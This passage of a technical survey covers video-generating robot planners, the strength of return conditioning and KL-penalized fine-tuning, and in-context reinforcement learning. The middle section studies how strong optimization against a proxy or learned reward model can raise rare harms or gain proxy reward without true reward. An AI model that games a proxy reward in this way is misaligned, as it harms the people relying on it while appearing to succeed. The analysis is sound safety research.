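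To open a door, for example, the model generates a video of a human hand turning the handle. Other programs reconstruct the hand's position and shape in three dimensions, convert them to positions for the robot's wrist and fingers, and calculate the arm movements. The robot then follows the whole plan without generating another video.

With a two-fingered gripper, the robot succeeded in 14 of 40 trials on four basic tasks, compared with 5 for π0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. With unfamiliar objects or scenes, the robot succeeded in 13 of 40 trials, compared with 1 for π0. π0 received no further training for these tests, so the results do not show how well it could do if trained on this setup. A humanoid robot with a five-fingered hand succeeded in 34 of 60 trials, including 6 of 10 at opening a door and 2 of 5 at tearing off tape.

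*mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025) stops denoising before the video is finished and feeds the video network's internal activations to an action decoder, which works as an inverse dynamics model. The best stopping point was usually close to pure noise, and one pass through the video network was often enough. The decoder therefore needs what the network has computed about the likely future, but not sharp images. Pai and colleagues report that their method needed a tenth as much robot data as a conventional VLA model.

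### Systems that generate video and actions together

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings of people operating a two-armed robot, starting from a 14-billion-parameter video model. They tested it in new places with new objects. A task counted as new if its combination of motion and object type was absent from the robot data, so folding socks was new even if the data included folding shirts. Unfinished tasks could earn partial credit.

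| Test | Runs | DreamZero | Best VLA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One-armed robot, new tasks | 40 | 49% | 33% |

Partial credit makes these results look better than a count of completed tasks would. On the one-armed robot, DreamZero finished 9 of 40 new tasks (22.5%), while the two VLA models finished 5 and 3.

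*Cosmos Policy* (2026) adapts a smaller video model without changing its architecture. It inserts extra "frames" filled with copies of the numbers for an action sequence, and the model learns to denoise these along with real images. The model also predicts the camera images at the end of the action sequence and the expected return-to-go from there. In normal use, the program discards those two predictions and carries out only the actions.

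The resulting policy succeeded in 98.5% of 6,000 trials on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark where the VLA model π0.5 scores 96.9%. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded in 67.1% of 3,600 trials after training on 50 demonstrations per task, while the next-best methods scored 66.4% with 300 demonstrations per task. On a physical two-armed robot, it averaged 93.6% over 101 trials of four tasks, such as folding a shirt and putting candy in a resealable bag.

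Later systems score higher still on some benchmarks. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) lists 92.2% for LingBot-VA and 92.8% for its own R²-WAM on RoboTwin 2.0, compared with 79.8% for π0.5. But generating video adds little on familiar tasks like those in LIBERO. In the same paper's comparison of two versions of a model on that benchmark, the one that generated video before actions scored 98.6%, and the one that predicted actions directly scored 96.8%. With an improved training recipe, the gap shrank to 0.7 points (99.1% against 98.4%).

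Training only on successes also makes a model's predictions too optimistic. The first version of Cosmos Policy could predict that the robot would keep hold of the bag's slider when its grip would actually fail. A copy retrained on 648 recorded runs, including failures, then predicted the results of several candidate actions. Choosing the action with the highest predicted value raised the average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks, but each decision took about five seconds. This method again uses the search design, and its improvement depended on failed runs that a success-conditioned planner would leave out.

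### When a convincing video is not a workable plan

Chen, Zhang and colleagues started from Wan 2.1, a general video model, and measured how often generated videos contain a usable plan. They asked outside participants to photograph everyday scenes and propose tasks, such as flushing a toilet, and kept 100 of the tasks. Each model generated four videos per task, and human judges scored the videos at four levels.

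| The video shows | Large Video Planner | Wan 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The hand touching the right object in the right place | 87.3% | 83.9% |
| The correct final state, however it came about | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Correct contact and final state, with plausible motion | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| The same, with no visible physical errors | 44.0% | 20.5% |

Wan 2.1 usually starts the task correctly but often fails to finish it. About a quarter of the Large Video Planner videos that plausibly complete the task still contain a visible physical error. Judges also can't see everything that matters for a robot, such as whether a grip is firm enough to lift the object.

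In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested generated videos by carrying them out in a physics simulator. They gave eight models 101 kitchen tasks, tracked the gripper and the object through each video, estimated their positions in three dimensions, and had a simulated arm follow the path. Several models produced some successful runs, but visual quality was a poor predictor of success. Models also ranked differently on different visual measures. Of the seven general-purpose models, Veo 3.1 followed the instructions best but scored lowest on physical plausibility. A model trained on robot data did not consistently outperform the general-purpose ones.

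*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) ran a similar test and found that videos of human hands led to successful execution more often than videos of robots. This is probably because human hands are much more common in web video and generated hands keep their shape better, while generated robot arms often bend or stretch. The result supports Large Video Planner's approach of generating a human hand and translating its movements. Folding a towel was difficult even with human-hand videos, and tasks with many stages failed more often because errors accumulated. Training one video model on 50 robot recordings per task substantially improved its results.

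A run can fail even when the generated video is right. *RoboProbe* (2026) cautions that the program extracting the actions may fail on unfamiliar movements or deformed robots. Pai and colleagues tested their action decoder by giving it features from a real video of the task succeeding. The success rate was nearly perfect, so most of the failures with predicted video came from the prediction. Ye and colleagues likewise traced most of DreamZero's failures to its video, since the robot generally did what the video showed. But both decoders had trained on data from the robot they controlled. Large Video Planner instead uses general-purpose tools to reconstruct the hand, and their mistakes sometimes cause failures by themselves.

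*EVA* (2026) tries to close the gap by training the video model on feedback from an inverse dynamics model. Training makes a video less likely if the actions inferred from it are unstable or exceed the robot's limits. This training improved task success on two simulated benchmarks and a physical two-armed robot. The feedback can't catch every bad plan, because a smooth, feasible movement may still miss the object.

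### Replanning from new images

UniPi could in principle generate a new video after every action, but generating one could take a minute, so Du and colleagues always had the robot complete the original plan. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) used versions of UniPi that repeatedly generate a video from the current scene and carry out its actions. Large Video Planner needs several minutes per plan and does not replan, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues consider inadequate for dexterous tasks.

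DreamZero plans in chunks of 1.6 seconds. After each chunk, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's context with real ones, so prediction errors can't build up. If a block slips, the next chunk starts from an image of the dropped block. This is practical only because Ye and colleagues cut the time per chunk from 5.7 seconds to 0.15 seconds, partly by using fewer denoising rounds. In a table-clearing task, going from four rounds to one lowered the score from 83% to 52%, but training the model to choose actions from very noisy video raised the one-round score to 74%.

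DreamZero uses different models, robots and tasks from UniPi and Large Video Planner, so comparing it with either can't show how much replanning helps. The closest controlled comparison uses Yoon and colleagues' tree search, which is not a video planner. Periodic replanning more than doubled its success rate on the two-cube task.

### What web video adds

Robot recordings are scarce and mostly show a limited set of tasks, whereas web video shows people pouring, folding, tearing and untying things. A vision-language-action (VLA) model usually starts from a network trained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that such a network learns what objects are called from this training, but can learn how they move only from the robot data.

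Du and colleagues tested this by training UniPi on about 5,800 robot videos, with and without pretraining on web videos and images. A classifier that looked at the last frame judged 77.1% of the generated videos successful with pretraining and 72.6% without it. The difference is small, and no robot carried out the plans. Cosmos Policy was tested on a physical robot. Starting its training from random weights instead of the pretrained video model lowered its score for folding a shirt from 99.5 to 80.8 and made its movements jerky. In simulation, the score fell by only 3.9 points.

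Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero, which was pretrained on video, with VLA models pretrained on images and text, using the same robot data and a similar amount of computation. The VLA models with no earlier robot training scored almost zero, even on familiar tasks, and making them as large as DreamZero did not help. This is strong evidence for the whole approach, but it doesn't show how much the web video contributed, because DreamZero also learned to predict the images in the robot data, while the VLA models learned only the actions.

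A robot can also learn about a new task from video without any record of motor commands. Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks absent from its robot data. Its average score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from a different robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

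## Conditioning strength as optimization pressure

Return thresholds, percentile filters and guidance weights all shift probability from ordinary behavior toward behavior that scores well, so we can compare them by how much they shift it. The size of the shift matters for safety because a larger one can also make rare, harmful behavior more common.

### A common scale

Suppose a fraction q of the recorded episodes passes a return threshold. Conditioning on passing it removes the other episodes and makes each remaining one 1/q times as probable. The strength of this selection is log₂(1/q) *bits*, where each bit halves the fraction that remains. The strength is 6.6 bits if one episode in 100 passes and 10 bits if one in 1,024 does. In the A/B example, 26% of episodes succeeded, so conditioning on success applied 1.9 bits.

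Keeping the top fraction q of episodes is the same operation, with the threshold set by rank. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Exponential weighting has no cutoff and multiplies each episode's probability by exp(κ × return), with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. In a diffusion planner, a guidance weight ω roughly multiplies each plan's probability by P(outcome | plan)^ω.

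| Setting | Most that any event's probability can grow |
|---|---|
| Threshold that a fraction q passes, or top fraction q | 1/q times |
| Best of n | n times |
| Exponential weight κ | e^κ times |
| Guidance weight ω | No limit that depends on ω alone |

The best-of-n entry holds because the chosen candidate can contain an event only if at least one of the n draws contains it. Best-of-100 is slightly weaker than keeping the top 1%, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 draws falls in the top 1%.

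How strongly an exponential weight favors high returns depends on the data. Suppose one episode in 10,000 has a scaled return of 1 and the rest have 0. With κ = 10, the weight raises the share of those rare episodes from 0.01% to 69%. Keeping only the top 1% of episodes would raise it to 1%.

### The limit on rare harms

The 1/q entry follows from the definition of conditional probability. If E is the stated outcome, with probability q, and H is any other event, such as a collision, then:

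**P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / q**

The inequality holds because H and E cannot occur together more often than H occurs. If 1 in 10,000 recorded episodes contains a collision, then at most 1 in 100 of the top-scoring 1% does, even if every collision happened in that group. If we keep only the top 1 in 10,000, the limit rises to 1, so every remaining episode might contain a collision. The user does not have to know in advance which harms to look for, as long as ordinary behavior rarely causes them.

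Jessica Taylor used this idea to define the *quantilizer*, an agent that ranks actions from a trusted distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market. A pure maximizer would disregard the risk of accidentally causing a crash. If people trading normally almost never cause one, a quantilizer that imitates their better trades will rarely cause one either.

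Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best policy when all we know about the harm is its average under the trusted distribution. The harm might be concentrated in whichever actions gained the most probability, so limiting the worst case requires capping how much any action's probability can increase. If the cap is a factor of 1/q, the expected score is highest when the top fraction q of actions gets the full increase and all other actions get zero probability.

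Return-conditioned models and percentile behavior cloning select by the return an episode achieved, which includes luck, whereas a quantilizer ranks actions by expected score. The first two also depend on how well a network has learned the distribution, and small errors can matter when the harm is rare.

### Why randomness can break the limit

The 1/q limit applies to recorded episodes that had the stated outcome. It also applies to the policy a user runs if each action has a fixed result. Conditioning multiplies each action's probability by the chance of success after the action, divided by the chance before it. With fixed results, the chance after one action equals the chance before the next, so these terms cancel when the factors are multiplied, and the product is at most 1/q. With random results, bad luck can lower the chance of success between one action and the next. The terms then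 no longer cancel, and the product can exceed 1/q.

Suppose the warehouse's main aisle is clear on 90% of trips, and the cart then always arrives on time. On the other 10%, the aisle is blocked. The operators almost always take a long detour and arrive late, but one time in 1,000 they cut through an area full of workers. Half of those shortcuts succeed and half end in a collision. The expected counts in 100,000 trips are:

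| Situation | Trips | On time | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle clear | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Blocked, detour | 9,990 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked, shortcut | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The policy conditioned on punctuality causes about 5,000 collisions in 100,000 trips, 1,000 times as many as the operators. The conditioning seems very weak, since it applies only 0.15 bits, and under the limit collisions should become at most 1.11 times as common. They increase far more because every punctual trip used the shortcut when the aisle was blocked, so the conditioned policy always uses it in that situation. Meanwhile, the share of punctual trips rises from 90% to 95%, as Russo's improvement guarantee requires.

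The selection is weak at the start of the trip but strong at the blocked aisle, where only one trip in 2,000 arrived on time, which amounts to about 11 bits of selection. A program could guard against such strong selection by estimating the chance of the outcome at every state and reverting to plain cloning when that chance is too low.

Selecting separately at each step also weakens the limit, even in a deterministic world. A program that picks from the better half of the possible actions ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 1,024 times as likely.

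Much of the selection can also favor lucky outcomes rather than better actions. In the A/B example, only 0.24 of the 1.9 bits change how often the policy chooses each action. The rest select episodes in which the chosen action happened to work, and that selection has no effect on the next run.

### Exponential weights and reinforcement learning

Companies commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of texts and then trains the language model to score well on it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the usual form of this training has the same optimum as exponential weighting. Let π₀ be the original model, π the fine-tuned one, and r(x) the reward for a text x. Training maximizes:

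**average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)**

The KL term is the new-policy-first divergence from the discussion of trust regions, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π is:

**π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z**

Here Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. To see why π\* is the best policy, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise. So for rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of β = 0.1 has the same optimum as an exponential weight of κ = 10. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise treats fine-tuning as an update on evidence, where a strong penalty means a modest update.

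Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the texts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also separate the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it, such as fine-tuning, or sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable texts. The second method is conditioning on a yes-or-no outcome.

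Bai and colleagues found that average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Korbak and colleagues leave the reason open, but the exponential formula may also help explain it. If the original model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula predicts a gain of σ × √(2 × KL), so each further gain of the same size requires a larger move away from the original model.

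Conditioning and reinforcement learning give different policies when the environment is random. In Paster and colleagues' gambling task, where a winning gamble returns as much as the safe choice, weighting episodes by exp(return) makes the model gamble 33% of the time, and a stronger weight barely changes this. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 averages the gamble's results first, so it gambles 2.9% of the time, and less as β shrinks. Russo notes that practical methods based on planning as inference avoid this optimism by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and changing only the policy.

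### What a guidance weight does

A guidance weight raises the probability of the outcome to a power, which strengthens the preference for better actions and reduces variety. In the A/B example, B succeeds four times as often as A, so a weight of ω multiplies the odds of choosing B over A by 4^ω.

| Guidance weight | Share of B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 38.5% |
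| 2 | 64.0% | 58.4% |
| 4 | 96.6% | 78.0% |

These gains depend on accurate estimates. If a network overestimates an action's chance of success by a factor of 2, a weight of 2 increases the error to a factor of 4, and a weight of 4 increases it to a factor of 16. Real planners also depart from the formula because they apply guidance to noisy intermediate plans.

A good weight for one task may therefore be much too strong for another, which is consistent with Janner and colleagues needing very different weights for different tasks. Using a variety of weights also matters when a program searches over plans, and Yoon and colleagues' tree search did best with a wide range.

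### When a higher threshold makes the policy worse

The common scale measures how strong the selection is, but not whether it favors the right behavior. Russo illustrates the difference with a choice among 100 arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One arm reliably gives about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are often close to 0 or 1. The behavior policy picks all 100 equally often, and a pull counts as a success if its reward exceeds some threshold.

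Russo gives the 99 volatile arms slightly different distributions. For simplicity, the table uses one distribution, from the middle of Russo's range, for all of them. The second row uses the faithful labels described earlier, which mark each pull as a success with probability equal to its reward.

| Success criterion | Bits | Share of special arm | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (behavior policy) | 0 | 1.0% | 0.504 |
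| Faithful labels | 1.0 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than faithful labels because the special arm passes it 92% of the time and the other arms only 30%. At 0.99, the special arm passes 1.5% of the time and the others about 6%, so conditioning selects for volatility and produces a policy worse than the one that generated the data. Four bits of selection are enough to cause this, although the loss is small here because the special arm was already rare.

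Russo proved that two quantities determine how a substitute criterion, or *proxy*, compares with faithful labels:

**gain from proxy / gain from faithful labels = √(proxy influence / faithful influence) × alignment**

The gain is the first-order improvement in true reward at a given state. *Influence* is how much success rates vary between actions, as measured by the action-influence in Russo's main theorem. *Alignment* is the correlation between the actions' advantages under the proxy and under the true reward.

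In the simplified example, a threshold of 0.8 has an alignment of 1 and makes the gain 2.6 times as large, entirely through greater influence. At a threshold of 0.99, the alignment is −1, so conditioning lowers the average payment. Alignment can only be 1 or −1 in this example because there are just two kinds of arm. In Russo's version, alignment declines more gradually because the volatile arms also differ from one another.

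A learned reward model is also a proxy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared using an explicit KL penalty with stopping training at a chosen KL distance. At the same distance, the penalty produced a higher proxy reward but no additional true reward. A rising proxy reward is therefore weak evidence that further optimization is helping.

### Choosing returns for 41 Atari games

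Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, used exponential weighting to avoid setting a target return by hand. They trained one transformer on 41 Atari games, using 4.1 billion steps from every stage of DQN agents' training. At each step, the model predicts a probability for every return-to-go from −20 to 100. The program adjusts these predictions, draws a return, and has the model predict an action to match:

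**log weight of return R = log P(R | history) + κ × (R + 20) / 120**

Lee and colleagues set κ to 10, so a return 10 points higher gets 2.3 times the weight, and the top of the range gets about 22,000 times the weight of the bottom. If the model gives an 80-point return a 10% chance and a 20-point return a 90% chance, the program picks 80 points about 94% of the time. Because the weights multiply the model's predictions, the program favors returns that are both high and plausible. Lee and colleagues also tried drawing 128 returns and keeping the highest, which worked about as well.

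Averaged over the middle half of the games' scores, the model reached 126% of human performance, while the training data averaged 101%. The model beat a transformer clone trained on the same data in 31 of 41 games. In Seaquest it scored 5,174 against the clone's 1,176, but in Wizard of Wor it scored 188 against 444. Lee and colleagues also trained smaller models on only the top 10% of episodes. This filter improved the clone but made the decision transformer worse. The filtered clone still did worse than a decision transformer trained on all the episodes.

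A single exponential weight doesn't suit every game, because in many games no episode comes close to a return of 100. Suppose a game's returns never exceed 20, but the network mistakenly gives a return of 100 a 1% chance and puts the other 99% on 20. The formula alone would then make the program request 100 points 89% of the time. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that in some games the original method could select returns between 60 and 100 that were absent from the data.

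One variant replaces the exponential weight with one based on episode counts for each game. It labels the last 10% of a DQN agent's training episodes as expert, then weights each return by the share of episodes with that return that are labeled expert. In the game Amidar, this share peaks at a middling return, so requesting a return above that peak makes expert play less likely. The variant also corrects the model's predicted returns toward those in the data when the two disagree.

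Neither change requires retraining. On 39 games, the original method scored 1.35 times human level, the count alone 1.61, the correction alone 1.37, and both together 1.73. With both, scores rose by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. In Frostbite, the score fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the results for individual games are less certain than the overall gain. The method also assumes that the end of a training run contains expert play, which Tatematsu and Wachi acknowledge may not be true for every task.

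## Reinforcement learning inside a transformer's context

Lee, Nachum and colleagues' multi-game transformer could play 41 Atari games, but it did not get better at a game by playing it. Its training data did include agents improving, because it was recorded from DQN agents as they learned. But the model received only a short stretch of one episode at a time, and an agent hardly changes over so few steps.

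Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on *learning histories*. Each history records a reinforcement learner's whole training on one task, from its first poor episodes to its last good ones, and the transformer was trained on stretches long enough to show the learner improving. In a new task, the transformer then gets better from episode to episode. Its weights stay fixed, so everything it learns about the task has to come from its context. This is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves out decision transformers and RvS because they don't improve in this way.

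### How Algorithm Distillation works

Suppose every warehouse has its loading dock in a different, unmarked cell, so that a cart can find it only by trying cells until one gives a reward. Algorithm Distillation then works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reinforcement learner from scratch in each of many warehouses, and save every observation, action and reward in order.
2. Cut stretches of several episodes from these histories, and train a transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch.
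3. Put the cart in a new warehouse with an empty context. After each action, append the action and its result, dropping the oldest steps when the context is full, and continue across episodes.

The model is trained with the behavior cloning loss. The learning history contains rewards but no returns-to-go, so the user doesn't set a target return. The model improves because later episodes in a learning history are usually better than earlier ones, so after a few mediocre episodes the most accurate prediction is a slightly better episode.

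To imitate how a learner improves, the model needs a context of several episodes. If a learner first earned a reward at the dock in episode 40, it will tend to move toward the dock in episode 41. A model whose context begins with episode 41 has no record of the reward that explains those moves. In a grid task, Laskin and colleagues first saw improvement with a context of about one episode, and needed two to four episodes for nearly optimal results.

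Long contexts are not enough if the data contain only good episodes. Laskin and colleagues trained a second model, Expert Distillation, with the same architecture and context length but only on episodes from fully trained learners. An expert goes straight to the dock because its weights already encode the location, so its records contain no searching and no examples of what to do after going to the wrong cell. The same problem arose in the prize-and-frog case from Ortega and colleagues, because the expert knew something the model did not. Learning histories mostly avoid this problem because a learner's actions depend on its experience so far, although its weights also retain information from episodes that have dropped out of the model's context.

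### Learning curves and speed

Three of the test environments are dark grids, where the agent knows its own position but cannot see the goal. In Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps to find one cell in a 9 × 9 grid. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives a single reward per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. In the fourth environment, Watermaze, the agent sees images of a three-dimensional pool with a hidden platform. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the grids and 4,000 for Watermaze.

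Algorithm Distillation improved over episodes in all four environments. The benchmark was RL², a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its total reward over several episodes of the same task. RL² trained in the environments for a billion steps. Algorithm Distillation learned only from the records, but it matched RL²'s final performance in the grids and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. Expert Distillation stayed flat or got worse, except in Dark Key-to-Door, where the random starting position sometimes put the agent next to the key.

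The hard grid also needed *label smoothing* during training, which keeps some probability on actions other than the recorded one. This suggests plain imitation explored too little there.

In a new task, Algorithm Distillation learned in far fewer steps than DQN and A3C (a parallel relative of A2C), the algorithms that produced its data. Laskin and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they saved the data. A3C ran 100 copies of the agent at once and learned from all of them, but the researchers saved each copy's episodes as a separate history, so a single history shows improvement that took the experience of all 100 copies to produce.

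They also tried A3C with one copy, training it for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 tasks and keeping every tenth episode. The transformer again learned much faster than A3C, but it may not have found a better way to learn, since each shortened history shows ten times as much improvement per episode as the original. A3C also starts every task from random weights, whereas the transformer has already trained on thousands of similar tasks, and the comparison doesn't count that earlier training. A3C and DQN eventually reached slightly higher scores than the transformer.

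### Predicting the best action instead

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie et al., 2023) introduced the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT). Each training example contains a set of recorded steps from one task, a state, and the best action for that state in that task. The transformer learns to predict the best action from the steps and the state, rather than to imitate a learner. The recorded steps can come from random behavior, and for most tasks their order doesn't matter.

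Suppose a learner that has just found the dock goes straight back to it in 60% of its next episodes. A perfect Algorithm Distillation model would do the same, while a perfect DPT would go straight back every time. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes a general framework for such methods, in which one algorithm collects the steps in the context and another supplies the action to predict.

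| | Decision transformer | Algorithm Distillation | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Recent steps of one episode, with returns-to-go | Several episodes in order, with rewards | A set of steps from the task, with rewards, and the current state |
| Action to predict | The recorded one | The learner's next one | The best one |
| User's input in a new task | A target return | None | None, or existing records |

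DPT's drawback is that training it requires knowing the best actions in the training tasks. But Lee, Xie and colleagues found that actions from an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, worked about as well.

### Why predicting the best action leads to exploration

DPT's training doesn't reward exploration, but the model explores when the program samples from its predictions. Suppose the dock is in one of four corners, each equally likely. With an empty context, a perfect DPT gives each corner a 25% chance. If the cart tries the northeast corner and finds nothing, the other three rise to 33% each. Once the cart finds the dock, that corner rises to 100%.

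This amounts to *posterior sampling*, a method that draws one possible task at random, according to its probability given the evidence so far, and acts as if that task were the real one. For bandits it is also known as Thompson sampling. Lee, Xie and colleagues proved that DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling under these assumptions:

- The network fits its training distribution perfectly, and the training data cover every situation that can arise.
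- The recorded actions depend only on the recorded history, and not on hidden knowledge of the task.
- The network also receives its own earlier choices in the current episode, and has trained on sequences of best actions in that position.

The third assumption makes the cart stick to one guess about where the dock is, because a first move north counts as evidence that the dock is to the north. Without this assumption, each move is a fresh draw, so the cart could set out for the northeast corner and turn toward the southwest two moves later. Treating its own moves as evidence is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues warned about, but it does no harm here because the program clears those choices at the end of the episode and keeps only the cart's observations. The experiments used the simpler version without this input.

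The theorem also gives a bound on *regret*, the total return lost over K episodes compared with always acting optimally. Up to constants and logarithms, it is:

**regret ≤ C × H^(3/2) × S × √(A × K)**

H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. C is the largest ratio of any task's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as the cart gains experience, but a task that occurs in testing and never in training makes C infinite. The bound is also loose. For a 10 × 10 grid with 100 steps and five actions, it drops below the largest possible loss only after about five million episodes.

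Posterior sampling also misses actions that are useful only for the information they provide. If a cart could use one move to read a map that shows the dock, it should do so. But the labels come from a driver who already knows where the dock is, so reading the map never appears in them and a perfect DPT would never choose it.

In five-armed bandits, DPT matched Thompson sampling and UCB, a standard exploration rule that favors arms that have given high rewards or have rarely been tried. Lee, Xie and colleagues also trained DPT on ten-armed bandits whose rewards were related, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that did not use this relation. DPT learned to use it, clearly beat the algorithm that had produced the records, and nearly matched a method that was given the relation in advance. It could do this because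 its training labels were the best arms, not the recorded choices.

DPT also learned faster than Algorithm Distillation in a 10 × 10 Dark Room, but Lee, Xie and colleagues gave Algorithm Distillation a context of 100 steps, which is one episode. Laskin and colleagues had needed a context of two to four episodes.

### Learning, recognition or imitation

A model that improves across episodes may have acquired a procedure for learning new tasks. It may instead be identifying which of its training tasks it faces and doing what worked there, or just continuing a familiar pattern in which behavior becomes more purposeful over time.

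In some of the tests, DPT can succeed by recognizing which behavior from training fits the task. In Miniworld, an image-based task where the agent has to find the right one of four colored boxes, all four possible tasks occur in training. In a grid test with scrambled controls, the goal is always in the same corner, and DPT has to work out what each of the five actions does. It succeeded on all 20 arrangements that Lee, Xie and colleagues had held out of training. But reaching the corner and staying there takes only three of the five actions, so every arrangement shares its best policy with one other. If the remaining 100 arrangements were all in the training data, DPT had already been trained on the best policy for most of the 20.

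Held-out goals are better evidence against recognition. Lee, Xie and colleagues trained DPT with goals in 80 of the grid's 100 cells and tested it with goals in the other 20. Only the goal cell gives a reward, so a model that went to the nearest goal from training would earn nothing. DPT earned an average of 61.5 when given 100 steps of random movement, which had themselves earned an average of 1.1. It went directly to the goal whenever the random steps had touched it. The result also rules out the third explanation for DPT, since random steps contain no improvement to continue.

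Algorithm Distillation needs many training tasks before it generalizes. In Dark Key-to-Door, each task is one of 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. Models trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not improve on new tasks, and those trained on 37 to 151 improved a little. The models trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks did best. With 1,212 tasks, each of the 81 cells holds the key about 15 times, so the test tasks were new pairs of familiar positions. Familiar positions are not sufficient, because the models trained on 151 tasks improved only a little, even though about 85% of the cells would have held the key at least once if those tasks were random.

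In a bandit experiment by Laskin and colleagues, the test tasks differed more sharply from the training tasks. Rewards were mostly under odd-numbered arms in 95% of training tasks and mostly under even-numbered arms in 95% of test tasks. Algorithm Distillation, trained on histories from UCB, did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and Expert Distillation failed. Algorithm Distillation probably succeeded because UCB tries every arm regardless of its number, so its histories always show a full search. RL² probably failed because it was trained to earn rewards, and trying an even arm seldom helped in training. Algorithm Distillation therefore reproduced a search procedure here, though it had seen a few tasks with good even arms in training.

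Imitation of gradual improvement is harder to rule out. When Laskin and colleagues filled the context with episodes from some stage of a learner's training, Algorithm Distillation improved on them until it was nearly optimal, while Expert Distillation stayed at about the level it was given. A model that merely continued the usual trend would also improve. It would need the rewards to find a hidden goal, but it might use them in a very simple way. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that in-context reinforcement learning is the wrong interpretation of these experiments. The discussion there suggests that the model may copy the previous episode when it went well, or that sampling at a low temperature may favor successful behavior because it is more predictable.

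In a room with one hidden goal, the right strategy is to search until a reward appears and then keep returning to that place. A model's success in Dark Room therefore doesn't show whether it has learned only this rule or a more general ability to learn. It would be useful to scramble the rewards in the context and check whether the model's behavior still becomes more purposeful, but Laskin and colleagues do not report such a test.

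### Is it posterior sampling in practice?

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models meet two conditions that any posterior sampler must satisfy. First, in a simple bandit, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm should affect the next choice. Sorting the record by reward, or replacing an arm's rewards with other numbers that have the same average, should therefore make no difference. DPT failed this test in every bandit and at every context length.

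The failures may be weak evidence about how the network behaves in ordinary use. A record of 500 pulls sorted from the lowest reward to the highest would almost never occur in training, so the training loss does not determine the network's response to it. Also, with 5,000 samples per test, even a small difference is statistically significant. When Chen, Du and colleagues rebuilt the network so that order could not affect it, it still failed the test with replaced rewards.

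The second condition is that a model's present prediction should equal the average of the predictions it would make after generating the intervening actions and rewards itself. Similarly, a weather forecaster who expects to announce tomorrow that Saturday has a 70% chance of rain should announce 70% today. DPT predicts only actions, so Chen, Du and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in a record of Thompson sampling. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT failed all but two.

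The result for DPT′ is weak evidence, because even perfect inference could fail this test. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B's reward is fixed at either 0 or 1, with equal probability. B then has a 50% chance of being the better arm. But whenever DPT′ generates B as the best action, it also generates a reward of 1, which makes B certain to be better. When it generates A, B's chance of being better stays at 50%. The average later prediction is therefore 75%. GDPT does not have this problem, so its failures are stronger evidence.

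GDPT also earned nearly the same reward as Thompson sampling in one kind of bandit, even though it failed both tests. Good performance therefore does not show that a model reasons as the theory describes.

### Larger systems

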